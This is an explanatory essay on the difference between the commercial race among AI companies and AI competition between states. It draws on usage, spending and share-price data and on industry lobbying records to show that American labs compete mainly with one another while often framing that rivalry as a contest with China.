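# Commercial races among AI companies and AI competition between states

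## Two kinds of AI race

People often use "the AI race" to refer to either of two contests. The commercial AI race is the competition among companies for AI customers, revenue, investment, staff and chips. Interstate AI competition is the rivalry between governments, above all those of the United States and China, over the economic, military and political power that AI may bring them. Events in one contest often matter in the other, because companies build nearly all of the leading AI systems, and governments tax those companies, regulate them and buy from them. The consequences of losing are different in each contest.

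The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes "two barely controlled AI races" in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. One is among about five companies, though he allows that there could be as few as two or as many as a dozen. The other is between two superpowers.

| | Commercial AI race | Interstate AI competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who competes | Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and ByteDance | Governments, chiefly the American and the Chinese |
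| Prize | Customers, revenue, investment, staff, chips | Economic, military and political power |
| Whose rules | National laws, which courts and regulators enforce | Each government's own rules, plus any agreements between governments |
| What losing means | Customers and investors leave; the company may go bankrupt | The state loses security or influence over other states |

Courts can enforce a company's contracts and governments can ban its products, but no comparable authority stands above governments. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that regulation can sometimes keep competitors from cutting corners on safety, but that this is much harder beyond the borders of a single state. Rules made specifically for AI were limited in both contests when Ferguson wrote in June 2026. The American agency that works on AI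 standards had a budget of $10 million, which he reckoned was less than a top lab pays one senior researcher. President Trump had just signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary government review 30 days before release. Ferguson saw little sign of an agreement between Washington and Beijing to limit military AI.

Losing the commercial race hurts a company in ordinary ways. Customers move to a competitor, investors stop funding it, and it shrinks, sells itself or closes, though it may also recover. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) note that users increasingly switch between AI models based on cost and convenience, and that the rankings of the leading developers change from month to month. They concede that both sides have good arguments about whether any company can build a lasting advantage.

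A state has more to fear from falling behind than a company does. Rendall and his co-authors note that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that the United States or China, both nuclear-armed, would do so while superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) remains a theoretical possibility, but they do not rule it out. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) thought that a race between a state and a corporation could lead to the same neglect of safety as a race between states, but was unlikely to lead directly to armed conflict.

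Some writers think that the first country to build superintelligence could permanently dominate all the others. Arbel and Tokson reply that a lead would not last, because knowledge about AI leaks. Their best example is OpenAI's o1, the company's first model to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same type four months later. They think a country could win a lasting victory only by using a temporary lead to conquer or permanently disable the other country. Whether a lead lasts depends largely on whether AI systems that improve themselves would widen it faster than competitors could catch up. Arbel and Tokson expect self-improvement to bring diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual limits. The o1 case is limited support for their view,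 because OpenAI had put the product on sale for everyone to study. A government or company that kept its best system secret would be harder to catch up with, although Arbel and Tokson expect spies to close some of that gap.

### The companies and the governments' aims in late 2026

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. This takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI, Meta, Amazon and the chip designer Nvidia also make models.

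The Chinese field is wider. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all maintain their own families of models. So do some companies whose main business is something else, such as the food-delivery firm Meituan. Gul describes these companies as competing as fiercely with one another as with anyone abroad. The American labs mostly keep their best models proprietary and sell access to them, while Chinese developers are a major source of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone may download. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) explains that users with the necessary hardware can run such a model without the developer.

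In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House declared the United States to be "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and reasoned that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. This reasoning treats the companies' success as the means to national power. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how technology executives had pressed that view on Washington. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to create no new federal body to regulate AI and to stop individual states from obstructing the goal of dominance. However, Rendall and his co-authors point out that the government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is inconsistent with its talk of a race.

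Beijing's aims are harder to read from outside. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat its 2017 national plan for AI as a considerable step towards becoming a global technology superpower. Gul finds that China is more concerned with practical applications and spreading AI through the economy than with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent people. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the choice of "other axes of progress" to both constraints on the industry and government policy. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". A secret programme would leave few public traces, but the evidence better fits a government that is competing hard over AI in factories, exports and weapons without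 racing for superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger claim, that the actual race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

### What conflation is

People conflate the two kinds of race when they treat a fact about companies as a fact about states, or the reverse, without showing the link. For example, they may hear that a Chinese company has released a strong model and conclude that the Chinese government has grown stronger, without explaining how the government gains. Or they may read Beijing's national plan and assume that every Chinese developer is carrying it out.

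Export controls are government rules that require a licence to send goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals. In October 2022 the Biden administration used them to cut off much of China's access to the most advanced AI chips, and in 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more of the equipment and software for making chips. An account from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the change as a shift from restricting particular firms to controlling the development of frontier AI capability in China as a whole.

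In August 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that "China has made several efforts to preserve their chip access", listing smuggling, buying chips just under the legal performance limit, and investing in the domestic chip industry. Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, wrote to complain and later published his letter as *Careless talk on US-China AI competition?* (Sourbut, 2023). He asks who "China" refers to here and considers several answers.

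Readers normally take a country's name to mean its government when it is the subject of a verb, and Sourbut calls the sentence "baldly false" on this reading. The known facts support him on two of the three claims, since companies and vendors took those actions rather than the government. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #19* reports that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent ordered $5 billion worth of a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limit. It also reports that vendors got the smuggled chips secondhand from American buyers, or from Nvidia through companies based outside China. "Baldly false" is too strong for the third claim, because the government was investing in the domestic industry. Stephen Clare, replying to Sourbut, pointed to public subsidies for Chinese chip companies that could reach $150 billion.

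The sentence may mean that the government allowed or encouraged all this because it expects to seize the gains one day. Sourbut considers this reading coherent but a big stretch of the language. It could make all three claims true. But it needs evidence of what officials knew and wanted, and a separate argument that they would eventually take over what the companies had built, and the newsletter supplied neither.

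If "China" means the economy as a whole, the sentence is roughly right about the outcome, since chips did reach Chinese buyers and money did go into Chinese chipmaking. But it is wrong about intention, because an economy of more than a billion people does not make "efforts" or plans.

Sourbut prefers to say that people and organisations in China did these things, which makes all three claims true. But that wording no longer describes a national strategy, and it still leaves out the sellers. Nvidia designed the chip for the Chinese market, and some of the smuggled goods had American owners first. Sourbut points out that in these cases American and Chinese businesses worked together, against the wishes of the American government. A sentence with "China" on one side and "the US" on the other leaves out that cooperation.

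The Center for AI Safety agreed that its use of "China" had been ambiguous and rewrote the passage to name Nvidia and the US government as the actors. It also cut a sentence saying that the United States and China had competed for these chips for years, after Sourbut objected that companies were the ones competing and that Google cares more about Microsoft's supply than Alibaba's.

Some commenters doubted that country names are so misleading. Clare thought that Sourbut had underrated governments, which impose export controls, pay subsidies and decide what domestic companies may do. He noted that the Taiwanese government invited Morris Chang to found TSMC, now the world's leading chip manufacturer, and put up half of the starting money. Ben Millwood suggested that American companies can cooperate more easily with each other than with Chinese ones, because they share courts and a language,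 which makes contracts easier, but that each also gains more when a domestic competitor fails than when a Chinese one does.

In a further reply, a commenter wrote that most educated people do not think Google or OpenAI *is* the United States. They mean that such companies pay taxes there, hire more people there than in China, pass on skills and technology to other American businesses, and obey American law. In a conflict, the country could use what the companies have built and keep it from China.

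This is a good answer, and it shows why the definition of conflation ends with "without showing the link", since every item on the commenter's list is a link. Some of these links matter much more than others. Taxes and jobs come from any large industry, and few people would call a lead in car sales a shift in the balance of power. Wartime access would set AI apart, and the disagreement there is mainly about a question Sourbut had already raised, which is how quickly and completely a government could take over the AI staff, models and compute on its territory and use them for its own purposes. He said that people's intuitions on this differ a lot and that data may be hard to find.

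Anyone who says that a country is ahead in AI therefore needs to answer three questions. The claim that China is ahead in AI video, which a reader could easily take from Gul's article, illustrates these questions.

1. Who holds the lead? Here it is ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, whose Seedance model Gul counts among the most capable video generators. For some companies this question also takes in whether they belong to the country at all.
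2. In what are they ahead, and by what measure? In generating video, on Gul's judgement. A lead there implies nothing about chips, coding or weapons.
3. How does the lead reach the country? ByteDance's Chinese workforce and the tax office may gain, although even the revenue is uncertain, because ByteDance paused the model's global release after Hollywood studios threatened legal action. Anyone who thinks that the Chinese military gains as well has to say how.

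## Whom the leading AI companies compete with

The race among the leading AI companies would look much like the contest between governments if the companies took customers, staff and investors mostly from foreign rivals, and less like it if they took them mostly from companies in their own country. Economists have a measure that helps to tell which is true, and competition authorities use it to review proposed mergers.

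### The diversion ratio

When a company raises its price, it loses some sales, and the diversion ratio from that company to a rival is the fraction of those lost sales that goes to the rival. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluating Competition Among Firms* treats a higher ratio as a sign of stronger competition between the two companies, and applies the same idea to a group of rivals.

Suppose an American lab raises its prices and loses 100 customers. Seventy move to other American labs, ten to Chinese labs, and twenty stop buying AI. The diversion ratio is 70% to domestic rivals and 10% to foreign ones. By this measure, domestic rivals matter seven times as much to the lab as foreign ones.

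Market shares are a poor replacement for this calculation. Suppose the lab had 40% of the market, other American labs 30% and Chinese labs 30%. If customers who left for another supplier divided in proportion to market share, half of them would go to Chinese labs. In the earlier example, only ten out of eighty do. Conlon and Mortimer (2022), in *The Role of Diversion Ratios and Surveys in Horizontal Mergers*, object that assuming this defeats the purpose of the ratio, which is to find out which products are closer substitutes.

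They also warn that the ratio can depend on why customers leave. A small price rise drives away the customers who care most about price, and in AI these are probably the people most willing to try a cheap Chinese model. Withdrawing a product forces all its users to choose a replacement, including those who want the best model at any price.

Many customers pay several AI companies at once, so a company can lose work to a competitor without losing the customer. Customer counts can miss these losses, so it helps to count dollars or tokens too. Tokens are the chunks of text that models read and write, and developers usually pay by the token.

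### When Anthropic's newest models went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5, one of the leading AI products, on 9 June 2026. Three days later it took Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5, offline to comply with a US government order against their use by foreign nationals, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

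One source of evidence is OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of competing models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a small personal site, gives each model maker's share of the tokens users sent through OpenRouter.

| Developer | 2–8 June, before Fable 5 | 9–15 June, launch and shutdown | 23–29 June, offline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
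| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |

The post concludes that Anthropic's lost share went mainly to GLM-5.2, a cheap open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai. But Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points between the second week and the last, which is less than half of Z.ai's gain. Three other Chinese companies, MiniMax, Tencent and DeepSeek, lost a combined 9.3 points. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, in the middle of the shutdown, and would have won some users anyway.

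The picture looks different in dollars. Vercel, an American company, runs a similar gateway for businesses' applications. According to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. If all of OpenAI's gain came from Anthropic, OpenAI picked up about 70% of what Anthropic lost. This estimate is crude, since Anthropic's share had been about as low in April. Total spending on the gateway grew by 27%, so spending on Anthropic's models rose by roughly a fifth, even though its best model was mostly unavailable that month. In July, with Fable 5 back, Anthropic's share returned to 65.1%, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026).

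Few businesses left the American labs altogether. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) uses payment records from American businesses that manage their expenses through Ramp. The share paying Anthropic rose 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%, and the share paying OpenAI fell 0.1 points, to 39.5%.

The shutdown is a weaker test of competition between companies than it may seem. Customers had used Fable 5 for only a few days and were sending it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 stayed on sale, and the easiest replacement for a missing Claude model was probably another Claude model. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, saw this pattern on OpenRouter a year earlier. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped, but he saw no obvious change in the use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o or Llama.

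Eighteen days is also a short time for a large business to change suppliers, and Ramp's figures cover only American firms. Customers abroad had more reason to worry, because the order targeted foreign nationals. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reported concern about the reliability of American AI and an opening for Chinese labs seeking to expand overseas.

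### Customers who pay more than one lab

Over longer periods, the clearest customer shifts have been among American companies. Between late 2025 and early 2026, large numbers of businesses moved to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Bratton, in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models*, reports that in many cases this weakened the positions of Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and the coding tool Cursor.

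However, much of Anthropic's growth came from customers who kept their old supplier. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, examined whether businesses were dropping OpenAI for Anthropic in January 2026. About 4% of each company's customers were cancelling each month, and 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. He concluded that businesses were not switching and that Anthropic was mostly a second supplier.

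That conclusion was a little hasty. OpenAI then had 35.9% of the businesses in the data as customers, so losing 4% of them a month meant losing about 1.4% of all the businesses, while Anthropic was gaining 2.8 percentage points. Some of the businesses that left OpenAI could have gone to Anthropic. In May, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor, and that 52% of the businesses using OpenAI or Anthropic used both. Either switching had increased, or the two reports count it differently.

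The latest figures show a third American competitor, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX). Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that in October 2026, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, whose share had risen by 2.2 points in a month. He expects a three-way race that will push down OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices.

### Releases, price cuts and executives' motives

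The labs also watch one another's products. Evans (2026) described how OpenAI drew roughly level with Fable 5 in July by releasing its GPT-5.6 models, and launched ChatGPT Work, which did much the same as Anthropic's CoWork. In his view, the top few labs have followed this pattern since the start of 2025. OpenAI may have chosen the launch date of GPT-5.6 with Anthropic in mind, but a frontier model takes more than a few weeks to build, so OpenAI must have been well into developing it before Fable 5 came out.

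Prices can change much faster. According to Fortune (2026), the average price customers actually paid per million tokens fell by 38% at OpenAI between 1 August and early September, to 48 cents, and by 22% at Anthropic, to 90 cents. Kharazian told the magazine that Anthropic probably had some power to charge more, but that its advantage was shrinking as OpenAI won a growing share of tokens with lower prices.

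Executives' remarks also point to domestic rivals. In November 2026, Musk called his forthcoming Grok 4.8 "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, made by the American company Anthropic, and predicted that Grok 5 would pass it within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK. Such a public comparison is also advertising, and a company that wants American business customers has good reason to name the product they already use.

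Companies may be more candid in private documents. The Department of Justice looks at a company's internal deliberations to see whose prices, products and plans it monitors. Conlon and Mortimer prefer data on what customers do, because internal emails are a selective record and tend to mention more rivals than customers would seriously consider. The lists of competitors in investor filings need similar care, because a long list helps protect a company from the charge that it hid a risk.

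Customer data cannot show what motivates the people who run the labs. The head of an American lab might lose almost no customers to Chinese companies and still hurry because of what Beijing could do with a lead. Another lab head with the same diversion ratio might worry about OpenAI or Google and talk about China mainly because politicians respond to it.

### Staff, investors and chips

AI companies compete for staff on pay. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries, and that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He does not name the competitors, so it is unclear how much of this fierce bidding is between companies in different countries.

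Leading AI companies compete for investors. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that both companies are racing towards stock listings that could be among the largest ever, and that business adoption is a key measure for investors. Revenue is another such measure. Willison (2026), drawing on a Financial Times report, gives Anthropic's annualised revenue (a short period's revenue scaled up to a year) as $65 billion in July, up from $47 billion in May. OpenAI's was over $40 billion and had risen by 35% since the start of the quarter.

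Siegler (2026) points out in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Microsoft and Amazon are each large investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Economists study overlapping ownership because a company may compete less hard if its owners also profit from its rival. The price cuts of August and September suggest that any such effect is small here.

Chips are a special case because governments decide who may buy them. Under American export controls, American labs bid for the most advanced chips largely against one another, other American technology companies and buyers in permitted countries. Because this rivalry is partly a product of policy, it is a poor guide to who would compete in an open market.

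### Rivalry among the Chinese labs

Chinese labs also compete hard with one another. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that in May 2024 competition replaced technical progress as the main cause of faster price cuts for language models. It attributes the change to a price war that DeepSeek started and to OpenAI's release of the cheap GPT-4o mini.

The companies also compete on release dates. In January 2026 Moonshot AI, backed by Alibaba, upgraded its Kimi model shortly before DeepSeek was expected to release a new one. IEEE ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) describes this as heating up a domestic arms race. The lead among open models also keeps changing. The investor Tunguz traces it on OpenRouter from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi, before new models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek changed the shares again.

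Share prices offer another test, because investors who think a new model will take business from a company should sell its shares. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares price changes between 15 and 17 July 2026, when K3 came out. Shares in Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, fell by 35.1% and those in MiniMax by 17.1%. Futures tied to OpenAI fell by 5.0% and those tied to Anthropic by 1.8%.

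Taboga's explanation is that K3 added another credible supplier of near-frontier models, which did the most harm to labs that had little else to sell. Before K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model on a widely used index. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also have AI labs, but they have other large businesses too, and their shares moved far less (-0.7%, -1.3% and +3.9%).

He does not claim that K3 caused these changes. Companies were reporting earnings that week, chip stocks were already falling, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. The OpenAI and Anthropic futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where thin trading can make prices unreliable. Zhipu may also be a more volatile investment. Still, Zhipu's fall was seven times as large as OpenAI's, which is hard to explain by war or chip stocks alone. It also matches the OpenRouter figures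 from June, when Z.ai's rise coincided with larger losses for its Chinese rivals than for Anthropic.

### The pressure from cheap Chinese models

The main evidence that foreign rivalry is growing is how much people use foreign models. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese companies and had open weights, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Businesses can use such models for routine coding, summaries and customer service, and keep expensive models for their hardest problems.

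Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 11% in April to 29% in June and a record 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). The June figure covers four Chinese labs, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai.

Spending has shifted much less. Those four labs took just under 4% of June spending on the gateway, while the top four American labs took 95%. Anthropic's share of spending then rose in July. So far the American labs have kept the work that pays best, though they have lost some revenue from routine work that has gone to Chinese models.

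Ramp's payment records also show a small shift toward platforms offering open and Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported that the share of AI-buying businesses paying for these platforms rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. In June, 96.4% of the businesses paying for them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Some firms deal with Chinese labs directly, and DeepSeek topped Ramp's June list of fastest-growing software vendors. The Decoder's *Deepseek topped Ramp's trending software vendors in June 2026* (2026) reports that Kharazian doubts the trend will last, because of the security and competitive risks of sending data to a Chinese company.

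The number of firms using these platforms may understate the threat to OpenAI and Anthropic. The median business using them spent $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times the median for all businesses that buy AI. Kharazian also found that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. If some of those large customers are trying Chinese models, even a modest shift in their spending would hurt the two companies.

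Chinese models can also push American prices down without winning any customers. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a customer who could plausibly move to a free model can negotiate a better price and then stay. Counts of customers who switch don't capture this effect, because the American lab lowers its price before anyone leaves.

In his letter on the June figures, Kharazian took the absence of broad price cuts as a sign that the American labs were not losing much business, but cuts came soon afterwards. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) found that the average price had fallen 41% from its March peak, to $0.68 per million tokens, after OpenAI and Anthropic both announced reductions within a month. Chinese competition may explain part of the fall, but so may competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, and the price data do not show how much each contributed.

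A model with a lower price per token is not always cheaper to use. In one comparison in *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used 16,000, which offsets part of GLM-5.2's lower price. Jon Gordner, who runs a young software company, said in Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that saving a few dollars was not worth weeks of fixing a cheaper model's errors. But he also said that OpenAI and Anthropic were selling subscriptions at a heavy discount to attract users, and that once the discounts ended it would make much more sense to look at Chinese models.

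## Why company rivalry is described as a national contest

American AI labs seem to lose more revenue to one another than to Chinese labs, yet executives, politicians and reporters often describe the labs' work as a race against China. Some of them benefit from this description, while others use it as shorthand or sincerely believe that the country's safety depends on its companies staying ahead.

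### Country names as shorthand

Headlines may refer to "China" because a list such as "DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and several others" is too long. Researchers also group companies by country when they compile statistics, and readers can easily mistake the group for a single competitor.

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, compares the best American model with the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the American lead there fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *There's A 'Deeply Dangerous' Arms Race Emerging On Global Stage* summed up the Index's figures as "the U.S. lead in AI has all but vanished". But the Index was comparing models made by individual companies. The United States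 was still far ahead on other measures. Abiri reports that it had about ten times China's AI computing capacity, and $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion.

Writers who are careful to refer to companies can still spread the shorthand through the sources they cite. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to a Californian state senator that Chinese companies were quickly catching up with the best American models. It cited a New York Times article headlined "China Is Closing the A.I. Gap With the United States".

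People can describe company rivalry as a national contest without gaining from it, but this loose wording can also benefit companies. Werner (2024) noted in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used "we" in a Washington Post article to mean both himself and the United States. In the same article, Altman called for huge investment in AI infrastructure. A reader who accepts that "we" must stay ahead may not notice that much of the money would go to companies like his.

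### What companies gain

A company that wants a rule loosened normally has to persuade officials that the rule does more harm than good. This is easier if officials believe that a foreign rival's success would endanger the country, because the request then becomes a matter of national security. Scholars of international relations call this shift securitization. Werner adds that it works only if the audience accepts that the threat is real.

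In early 2025 the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, and it later published more than 10,000 responses (The White House, *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan*, 2025). OpenAI (2025) mentioned China 36 times in its 15-page response. In 31 of these mentions it used "PRC" or "CCP", the abbreviations for the Chinese state and its ruling party, even when discussing a private company ("the PRC's DeepSeek"). It called DeepSeek both state-subsidised and state-controlled without giving a source for either claim.

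| What OpenAI asked for | How it brought in China |
| --- | --- |
| Relief from state AI laws, with 781 bills proposed that year | States can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones |
| Protection for training on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the data anyway, and will win if American companies cannot |
| Tax credits, loans and purchase guarantees for data centres | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects that the Communist Party backs |
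| Faster federal approval of AI tools, and paid national security projects | Beijing has ambitious targets for using AI in its government and military |

OpenAI would have wanted all of this even if DeepSeek had never existed. Transformer calls "beating China" an all-purpose catchphrase in the document, which seems fair for copyright and loans. The argument about state laws is stronger, since a Californian regulator can fine a company in San Francisco more easily than one in Hangzhou. But Chinese companies also face regulation. Abiri notes that since 2023 they have needed security assessments before releasing generative AI to the public, and that this delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months.

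Google and Anthropic made arguments similar to OpenAI's. Google told the White House that there was a "global AI competition" and asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked for the removal of barriers to rapid deployment and warned that energy shortages could drive American developers abroad.

The 2024 campaign against California's SB 1047 made the argument about China more to some audiences than to others. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for safety before release and hire outside auditors. On stopsb1047.com, a website it paid for, Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its letter to Scott Wiener, the bill's author, the firm listed seven flaws, such as the burden on startups and the threat of criminal penalties, none of them about China. OpenAI (2024) mentioned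 China once in its letter to Wiener, while arguing that frontier AI should be a federal matter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but its opponents had raised so many other objections that the veto is poor evidence that the warning about China worked.

OpenAI mentioned China once in August 2024 and 36 times in its submission the following March. Its new audience was an administration whose stated policy was "global dominance", and OpenAI put that policy at the top of the submission. However, DeepSeek had released its R1 model between those dates, which gave everyone more reason to talk about China.

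Since then the industry has put more money behind the same message. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a $100 million network of political committees that promises to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* reports that the network's leaders said New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, would help China win. The network's advocacy arm, Build American AI, aims to promote federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Yet IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, citing a WIRED investigation, describes a campaign that paid social media personalities to praise American AI and warn about China. The Tech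 Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from a group that opposes the network, calls these ads undisclosed. If so, viewers could not easily tell that the ads' funders mainly wanted to change who regulates AI in America.

The American labs need China for their argument against safety laws partly because they compete mainly with one another. If a law slowed all of them equally, each would lose little business, because customers who left one American lab would mostly turn to another. Such a law looks like a competitive disaster only if there is a strong competitor that it does not bind. The labs' complaint is more plausible now than it was in 2024 because cheap Chinese models have improved.

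The AI Now Institute, an American research group that is critical of large technology companies, argues that the industry has also used the race to argue against antitrust and privacy law and to obtain public funding. One of its examples is a photographed page of notes that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg brought to a Senate hearing in 2018. For a question about breaking up Facebook, the notes read: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies."

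In reply, AI Now cites a 2021 executive order by President Biden, which held that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition, not tolerance of domestic ones. It also notes that Beijing was tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent at the time, so the Chinese giants were not as free to operate as Facebook feared.

### What officials gain

"Stay ahead of China" is a goal that voters understand and both parties accept. It also helps officials pass measures. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Werner thinks climate spending and some other large investments were possible only because of this framing, which would explain why officials with quite different aims use it.

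But she and Samm Sacks overstate its power. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and argued that America should beat China by out-innovating it, without European-style rules. Arbel and Tokson quote advertisements for the ban saying "we can't let China get the upper hand", but Congress did not enact the ban.

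The goal of winning the AI race is vague enough to support opposite policies. Biden's officials used it to justify restricting chip exports. Under Trump, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used it to defend scrapping Biden's safety order, and said that winning meant having the world run on American technology.

Chinese officials use similar language. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. Abiri thinks this attitude influenced the 2023 rules on generative AI, since regulators dropped a plan to license every product in advance, though they kept strict controls on content. He admits that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives because its deliberations are secret.

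### The belief that a private lead protects the country

Many people would describe the companies' rivalry as a national contest even if nobody paid them to. They expect AI to improve weapons, intelligence gathering, cyber defence and the productivity of whole economies. The American government does not build frontier models, so it depends on companies that do. If those companies lead, they argue, the United States and its allies will have the best systems first. If Chinese companies lead, the Communist Party will have them first, because it can compel those companies to cooperate. They think slowing American labs down would not stop anyone from building powerful AI, and would only make it more likely that an authoritarian state builds it first.

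Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told Congress that whoever has the best AI models and infrastructure will probably win the 21st century, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) argues that AI is becoming part of the industrial base that supports economic and military power. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) attributes the US and Chinese governments' huge investments in AI to its potential to make states more powerful.

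Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for an "entente" in which democracies build AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their rivals. The democracies would then offer a share of the benefits to countries that become more democratic.

People who reason like this explain how a company's lead becomes the state's lead, so they are not conflating the two races, though they may be wrong about how reliable that link is. Werner thinks the talk of a race is dangerous, but she still finds that the early writings of Altman and Amodei show a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all game. She shares their belief that AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage.

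### Does self-interest explain what companies say?

Companies' views about China often match their financial interests, and chips are the clearest example. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. When the government tightened the controls in 2025, Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of sales in one quarter. Anthropic, which sells no chips, wants stricter controls, which leave its Chinese competitors short of chips.

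Both companies' positions would match their interests if the companies were cynical, but they would probably also match if the companies were sincere. People who think that AI could decide the fate of nations are more likely to found or join a company like Anthropic, and people who think that technology does most good when it spreads will feel at home selling chips to the world. Staff also learn from their work. Nvidia's staff see customers who might turn to a Chinese supplier, while Anthropic's see how fast models improve. And most of us find it easy to sincerely believe things that are good for our employer. The match therefore does little to show whether the companies are cynical or sincere.

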